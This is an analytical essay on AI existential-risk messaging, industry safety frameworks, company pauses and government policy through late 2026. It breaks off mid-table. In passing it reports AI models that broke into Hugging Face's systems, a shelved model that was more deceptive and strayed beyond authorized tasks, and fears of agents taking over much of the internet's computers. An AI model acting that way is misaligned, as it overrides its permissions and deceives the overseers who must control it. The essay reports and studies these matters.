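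The evidence on the other side is mostly about official language. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk, notes that the question of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that this had a downside. Until a few years ago, he writes, policymakers who spoke of AI risks meant proven ones. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

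The language did change, although the White House had already discussed superintelligence in 2016. Kayser-Bril shows that the retreat followed the fear, but this is not enough to establish that the new language weakened the AI Act. Companies had commercial reasons to oppose the law and would surely have lobbied against it anyway.

His case is stronger for particular events. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the Bletchley summit emphasized existential risk, and they defend the choice by pointing out that climate summits prioritize global warming over habitat loss. This is a good reason to choose the topic, but in giving it they also concede that a summit's agenda has limited room.

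Some politicians have accepted the critics' warning. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords still thought it impossible to rule out catastrophe.

The fall of 2026 offered a harder test, because extinction warnings were more prominent than ever. About five weeks after Coxon's posts, eight states brought their coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Lawyers need time to prepare such cases, so the lawsuits show only that the warnings didn't stop action already under way. We can't tell whether the warnings kept officials from starting anything new.

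The same gap weakens the figures on grants. ChatGPT raised interest in all aspects of AI, so ethics groups might have received even more money if extinction had stayed a fringe concern, but nobody has a comparison that would show this. Based on the available record, extinction talk is unlikely to have replaced work on present harms, but it is unclear how much it slowed that work's growth.

Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument in 2023, said when Hoes and Gilardi published their paper that he had been wrong and had thought so for more than a year. He didn't think the fear about advocacy and policy had come true either. He thought safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

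### Which warnings make people act?

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings are a poor way to win support for regulation, which could be true even if the warnings leave other worries intact. They work for the Seismic Foundation and two partner organizations and campaign on AI risk themselves. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

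In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Campaigners like this method because people can't call every message excellent, as they can on a rating scale.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and its highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on three sentences.

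The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the last-placed theme would have moved people on its own. People may also pick a message as compelling without acting on it. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for extinction's poor result:

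1. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may defend themselves by rejecting the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that improves faster and faster feels unrealistic.
3. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so the self-reference effect, which helps stories about children, works against warnings of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experiments on AI. Their results fit the third explanation, about familiarity, better than the first, about reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. So did messages about children, a theme that led people in the focus groups to bring up the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues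 also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing opinion and policy. They say it worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, which again suggests that familiarity matters more than whether a message mentions death.

### Did September 2026 prove them wrong?

Less than a year later, Coxon said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and a great many people listened, including politicians. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime" in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

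Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that a bold message would attract attention but that most people would then dismiss it. They even suggested that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". That claim now looks much too strong. By that September, liberals were much more concerned about extinction than in 2023, though conservatives were not.

Their advice to talk about jobs and children is harder to reject. Nobody has made the comparison needed to refute it, with an equally well-placed employee who resigns over job losses. Coxon's warning also had advantages that most extinction messages lack, including recent incidents and existing anger about data centers. Trippenbach and colleagues had themselves argued that AI was becoming part of a wider set of grievances.

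Ordinary worries about AI didn't disappear, either. That same month, CBS News found Americans concerned that AI might take jobs, and respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll still worried more about misuse of AI than about AI itself. Neither poll compared the same people before and after Coxon's posts, but the results aren't what one would expect if fear of extinction had displaced all other concerns.

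### An evening at Harvard

Hearing the extinction argument at length may persuade people who are not persuaded by a single sentence. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that training on human writing helps models understand human values. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

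*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys that attendees could answer before and after the event. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

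The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. The survey offered seven ranges, Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, and the median person moved up one range from "40–60%". The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

People new to the argument changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a high starting point doesn't explain why no expert went up. This may help explain why Field's short texts barely changed AI experts' opinions.

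Little more than an hour passed between the two surveys, so something about the evening, rather than outside news, probably changed people's answers. Without a control group, it is impossible to tell what did. Soares's arguments may have convinced people, they may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker in the room, or some may have thought harder the second time. Surveying a similar audience before and after an hour with a sceptic would have helped to separate these explanations. It would also have helped to hear from the 40 people who answered the first survey but have no matching second one, since some may have left unimpressed.

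The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Their estimate of the extinction risk started at 50%, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher in 2023, and 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The result therefore shows that an event can change the views of interested people, but it is weak evidence about people who wouldn't have attended. It also doesn't bear on the distraction argument, because Kestin and Soares didn't ask about jobs, bias or any other present harm.

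### When worries add up

If anything, one worry about AI often seems to strengthen another. In the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the catastrophe headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, and this effect was about two-thirds as large as the one on perceived existential risk. This makes sense, since a person who learns that developers can't reliably control their models has a reason to distrust the software that screens job applications. But in the June experiment the effect was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence that one worry strengthens another in individuals is modest.

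Campaigners can deliberately combine worries about extinction with other concerns about AI. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, says that it clearly risks other catastrophes, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. Critics can thus use the industry's own warnings to argue against it, whereas the distraction argument predicts that such warnings will draw attention away from present harms.

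Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will also increase concern about extinction risks. They compare AI with environmental policy, where people who cared about air quality, wildlife or energy eventually formed a single movement. A teenager's suicide could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. These measures might also catch a model that is dangerous on a much larger scale. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public and do nothing about larger dangers.

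Disbelief can spread just as worry can, so someone who finds the extinction argument ridiculous may become suspicious of everything else labeled "AI safety". Some remedies for present harms and for extinction risk also compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which a person focused on extinction might consider useless. Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to publish how they build their models, but someone who fears that dangerous models will spread might want those details kept secret.

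## How have AI companies responded, and do their warnings serve their own interests?

Critics who say extinction talk distracts from present harms often suspect AI companies of encouraging it on purpose. But the industry has never agreed on a message. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, while the heads of Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, who also expected to profit from AI, played down the danger. Some of these leaders have since changed their positions, and by late 2026 several companies had held back models or asked for new laws. Whether the companies are sincere and whether their measures work are separate questions, and answering them would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

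### Who dismissed the risk, and who has moved

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became less dismissive of fears about AI between 2016 and 2025, though he still hadn't endorsed the extinction argument. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was claiming only that nothing Meta or its rivals were working on for the following year came close to posing an existential risk. In July 2025, when he announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

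By contrast, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, became more dismissive of the risk. In 2015 he considered an AI uprising very unlikely but worth some thought. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", because nobody yet knew how to design a system smarter than a house cat.

Executives within other companies disagreed with each other. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about artificial general intelligence arriving, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had just signed the extinction statement. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, now says there is "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

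Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his emphasis twice. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. The only specific drawback he named in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. On November 30, 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen quote the two men's warning that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control".

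Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been more consistent. He signed the 2023 statement, in September 2026 backed the call for a slowdown, and in November endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Dario Amodei has worried about AI's risks throughout his career, but he used to oppose slowing down. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was about AI's benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explained that people needed something inspiring to fight for, then turned to the dangers. As recently as June 2026, Anthropic declined to pause alone. It argued that a pause by one lab would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown needed several labs in several countries that could check on one another (Quartz, 2026).

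Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computers. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. On September 6, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who took a similar view and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

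### From a fear to a threshold

AI companies' safety frameworks focus on dangers that can be tested. A company can test whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, but not whether it will end humanity. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company names capabilities that would make a catastrophe more likely, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

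OpenAI's April 2025 version had two thresholds in each of three areas. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
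| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

The last row comes closest to the fear of AI acting on its own, because a system that can do AI research could improve itself without people understanding how. The other two rows concern misuse, and an employee who finds the extinction argument absurd could run those tests in good conscience.

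Anthropic's lower biology threshold is an example of how a test leads to a safeguard. The threshold is whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Plans written without Claude scored 25% on average and those written with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

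Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models had reached the threshold, but it could not do so for Opus 4, and its policy called for acting even without proof. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous help. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the other protections. For instance, it limited how fast data could leave its computers.

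Making a weapon takes much more than a good written plan. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI help. This is compatible with Anthropic's result if models help more with planning than with handling equipment. Anthropic also chose the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself.

Frameworks of this kind mostly measure what a model can do, but the Hugging Face break-in also depended on what the models tended to do. They don't cover a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, and in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, saying that other policies would deal with it. A company can change its own rules, too. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the least careful company could end up lowering the standard for others.

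### What companies did in late 2026

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Shelving a finished frontier model is more expensive than signing a statement, although OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

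Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September, and THE Journal described it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. If Microsoft can train models to follow these rules, it will have dealt with the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in. It had not yet used the draft in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

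Anthropic and OpenAI have both brought in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

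Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. He doubts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will stay independent, since many will apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, people with money in Anthropic will probably be paying them. Karpf thinks the evaluators will probably be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron.

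Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answered this by asking Congress to make such evaluators compulsory. He also proposed that companies assess each new frontier model's risks, that government agencies or licensed outsiders test it, and that the government be able to block releases and internal training. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

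Amodei still opposed a pause. He thought that it was infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

### Six weeks and three days

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new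 frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in its model the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them in January.

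Waiting periods do more, provided companies apply them to every new model. The table gives Lifland's forecasts and those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
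|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In this model, even the 60-day wait gains only about a third of a year, because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

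Both sets of estimates come from one model, so they aren't independent, and Lifland says the model's results are highly uncertain. He also thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate. His group wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement, so it has reasons of its own to find Anthropic's measures inadequate. More importantly, counting days leaves out part of the delay's purpose. If better security during those six weeks prevents theft of the weights, the delay could be valuable even though it postpones almost nothing.

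People who wanted a halt were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In early November, before Amodei announced these measures, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Even with the wait, Anthropic could therefore still be moving faster than it had in the past.

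### The money on both sides

Others in the industry were paying to keep regulation light. Much of their money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants a single set of national rules to override state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

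A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Totals for "AI money" therefore don't measure opposition to regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's.

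The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. But two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won all the races that were never in doubt, but most of the groups' money in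 competitive races went to losers. Democrats did well generally in November, so these defeats don't show that AI money put voters off. Altman had said in October that the industry's political money clearly wasn't working.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attacked the companies that wanted more rules. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". When Amodei published his proposals for Congress, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that are supposed to restrain an industry but protect its leading companies.

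Sacks's argument was about fixed costs. If testing and auditing a model costs $5 million, a company that earns billions from one family of models would hardly notice, but a firm that sells dozens of small custom models would go bankrupt. This is a real danger in any law that covers small models, but Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies and frontier models, so the objection depends on how Congress defines "frontier". VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A definition broad enough to satisfy these advocates would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

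### The claim that fear is a business strategy

Sacks sees the warnings as a way to get rules that hurt competitors, while critics on the left more often see them as a way to avoid rules. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He writes that most industries have since copied the cigarette makers, but that AI companies instead exaggerate a future danger to make present ones look small and to make themselves seem the only ones able to control their creations. He claims that Elon Musk tried something similar in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary high-speed transport system, to undermine a planned railway in California. He also points out that executives who signed the 2023 pause letter didn't pause.

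Philip Ball, a science writer, doesn't think the companies are simply lying. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who create technology nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. By that logic, if AI is the product of their genius, it must also be extraordinarily dangerous. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall also asks why the industry calls AI essential and inevitable while warning that it may exterminate everyone. He points to a social world of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, whose members work both at AI companies and in the organizations that warn about them. Their shared beliefs could explain why so many insiders sound alike, even without a business plan.

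These accounts are easy to confuse because they all treat the warnings with suspicion, but they imply different behavior. If companies use fear to avoid regulation, they should oppose binding laws about catastrophic risk, whereas if they use it to burden competitors, they should welcome such laws. If they sincerely believe the warnings, they should sometimes accept losses that bring them no advantage.

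### What the record shows

The warnings predate the companies' products and, in some cases, the companies themselves. Altman wrote his 2015 post ten months before OpenAI was announced, and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Bostrom and Hawking, whom Ball himself mentions, had no AI to sell. This makes it unlikely that the industry invented the fear to escape the laws of 2023. The evidence is weaker for Altman, who was already planning a lab in 2015. That June he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

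Most of the biggest AI companies have played down the risk of extinction, which suggests that fear of it isn't good for AI businesses in general. At the end of 2024, Musk appears to have been the only head of one of the largest technology companies calling AI an existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and urged him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

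In 2024, however, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Leaders at two of those companies had publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. This lobbying fits the claim that companies warn of catastrophe while resisting rules meant to prevent it, but it fits Sacks's account badly. The California bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a large company hoping to burden its smaller rivals should have had less reason to fight it.

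Anthropic fits Sacks's account better. It asked for changes to the California bill, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it now wants Congress to require practices it has already adopted. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company signed a letter in July 2026 defending AI models that anyone can download, but Anthropic, which sells access to its own models, did not. Its absence could reflect a wish to protect its market or a fear that criminals will remove the safeguards from downloadable models.

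A waiting period is harder to classify. If it applied only to the most capable model, it would hurt the leading company, which in September was Anthropic, according to Karpf. A waiting period for all companies would help the leader by roughly preserving their current order.

Amodei's strategy depends on Anthropic benefiting from a reputation for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "race to the top", in which safe practices attract employees and customers, which forces rivals to adopt the same practices. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Some commercial benefit from safety is therefore not an objection to the strategy. A better test is whether Anthropic accepts losses that outweigh this benefit.

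The evidence on whether the companies' warnings serve their own interests is mixed. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and delaying a training run were expensive, and neither was necessary for good publicity. Yet Karpf observed in September that Anthropic wasn't worried enough to delay its stock-market listing. The company disclosed the training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the money. Brockman's position is the most awkward, because he co-signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence while he was among the biggest donors to a network that favors light regulation. He might want strict national limits and no state laws, but the network's campaigns give no sign of that.

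The warnings have also caused the companies trouble. Nonprofits have quoted them in court, and by October lawmakers and the White House saw AI's leaders as a political liability, according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. This trouble doesn't settle whether the warnings began as a strategy, because strategies can fail, but a purely calculating company would probably have stopped issuing them by now. Some of the warnings also come from people with less to gain than a chief executive. More than 1,200 AI workers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the day after its release, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

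No single motive fits the whole industry. OpenAI's record in 2023 and 2024 partly supports the claim that companies use fear to avoid binding rules, though there are other explanations, such as ordinary dislike of regulation. Anthropic's leaders seem to believe their own warnings and to prefer remedies that suit them. Meta and Nvidia did well while dismissing the danger.

### Why motive doesn't settle the question

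A financial interest in a claim about AI does not make the claim false, whether it is a warning or a reassurance. People who play down the risks have financial interests too. Huang sells chips, Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI startups, and Sacks has made his career as a technology investor.

Motive matters when people have to take someone's word. Cigarette makers lost the argument because researchers could compare smokers with nonsmokers, so what executives said no longer mattered. Nobody can make such a comparison for extinction, and many readers rely on insiders' estimates, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Readers can reasonably give such a figure less weight if it comes from someone whose employer benefits from it. But Geoffrey Hinton had left Google by the time he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television, as Ball recounts, so an employer's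 interest can't explain his view.

Ball has a better reason for doubt. Training a language model doesn't teach anyone to forecast what AI will do to humanity, though journalists tend to assume that the people who make AI know best. This objection would apply even to an engineer with no financial stake in AI.

Other claims depend much less on trust. Hugging Face could confirm that OpenAI's models had broken into its systems, and other researchers can repeat a test of whether novices write better plans with a model's help. Even a reader who thinks every AI executive is lying can learn something if METR reports that a model deceived its developers.

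## What have governments accepted, and under what name?

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test AI models itself rather than take companies at their word, and the United States soon followed. Both countries have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and in September 2026 an American president called the extinction warnings a hoax. But officials' actions have changed less than their language. Both governments kept testing models under the new names, and California passed a law on catastrophic risk in the same year that the federal government stopped talking about safety.

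### The declaration at Bletchley Park

A week before hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It gave both misuse and problems of control as possible causes, but didn't mention extinction. It also covered bias and privacy, so governments concerned only with those issues could sign it too.

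Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, went to London for the summit and tried to widen the meaning of "existential" beyond extinction to include product harms. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

The declaration created no legal duties. A smaller group of countries, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test frontier models before release, but this agreement was also voluntary. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. On paper, this committed them to stop under some conditions, which few later agreements do.

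### From safety to security

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. Vice President J.D. Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but he suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves. David Sacks voiced a similar suspicion in 2026.

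About 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had complained about excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement didn't adequately address national security or how global governance would work in practice, so its refusal didn't mean it had stopped worrying about AI.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

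| Country | Duties as a safety institute | Duties under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test advanced models for misuse, loss of control, weak security and harm to society, including bias; do safety research; share information | Test for serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks; study criminal misuse with the Home Office; leave out bias and freedom of speech |
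| United States | Develop safety tests and guidelines; make voluntary testing agreements with companies; work with other countries' institutes | Make voluntary testing agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; assess foreign models; resist "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". This was mostly true of its work on extreme risks. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But it dropped its work on bias, so people worried about discrimination lost an official program, while the institute's name lost the word "safety". Critics of extinction talk could fairly cite this as a case of present harms losing out, although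 the government replaced bias with cybercrime and fraud, which are also present harms.

The American change was more substantial. "Demonstrable" is a hard standard for a danger that nobody has seen yet, and none of the new center's examples involved AI acting on its own. Yet the center kept testing American models. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 also called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, which safety researchers had wanted for years.

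By February 2026 the Bletchley vocabulary had largely disappeared from the summits as well. MeriTalk compared the 2023 declaration with the one from that month's summit in New Delhi, which stressed "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, recalled that Vance had tried to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among Kratsios' themes.

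Four months later the same administration arranged to see frontier models before the public does. Trump's June order, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The framework was voluntary, and the government kept it confidential. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Early access for government testers was one of the main results of Bletchley, so this part of the safety agenda had survived under another name. But because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the testers look for loss of control or only for hacking and weapons.

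The European Union uses the term "systemic risk". Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code from July 2025 explains how to comply and requires every signer to examine four risks: loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### Two California bills

California shows more precisely what politicians will and won't accept, because state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the same danger and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed Senate Bill 53 exactly a year later.

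| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
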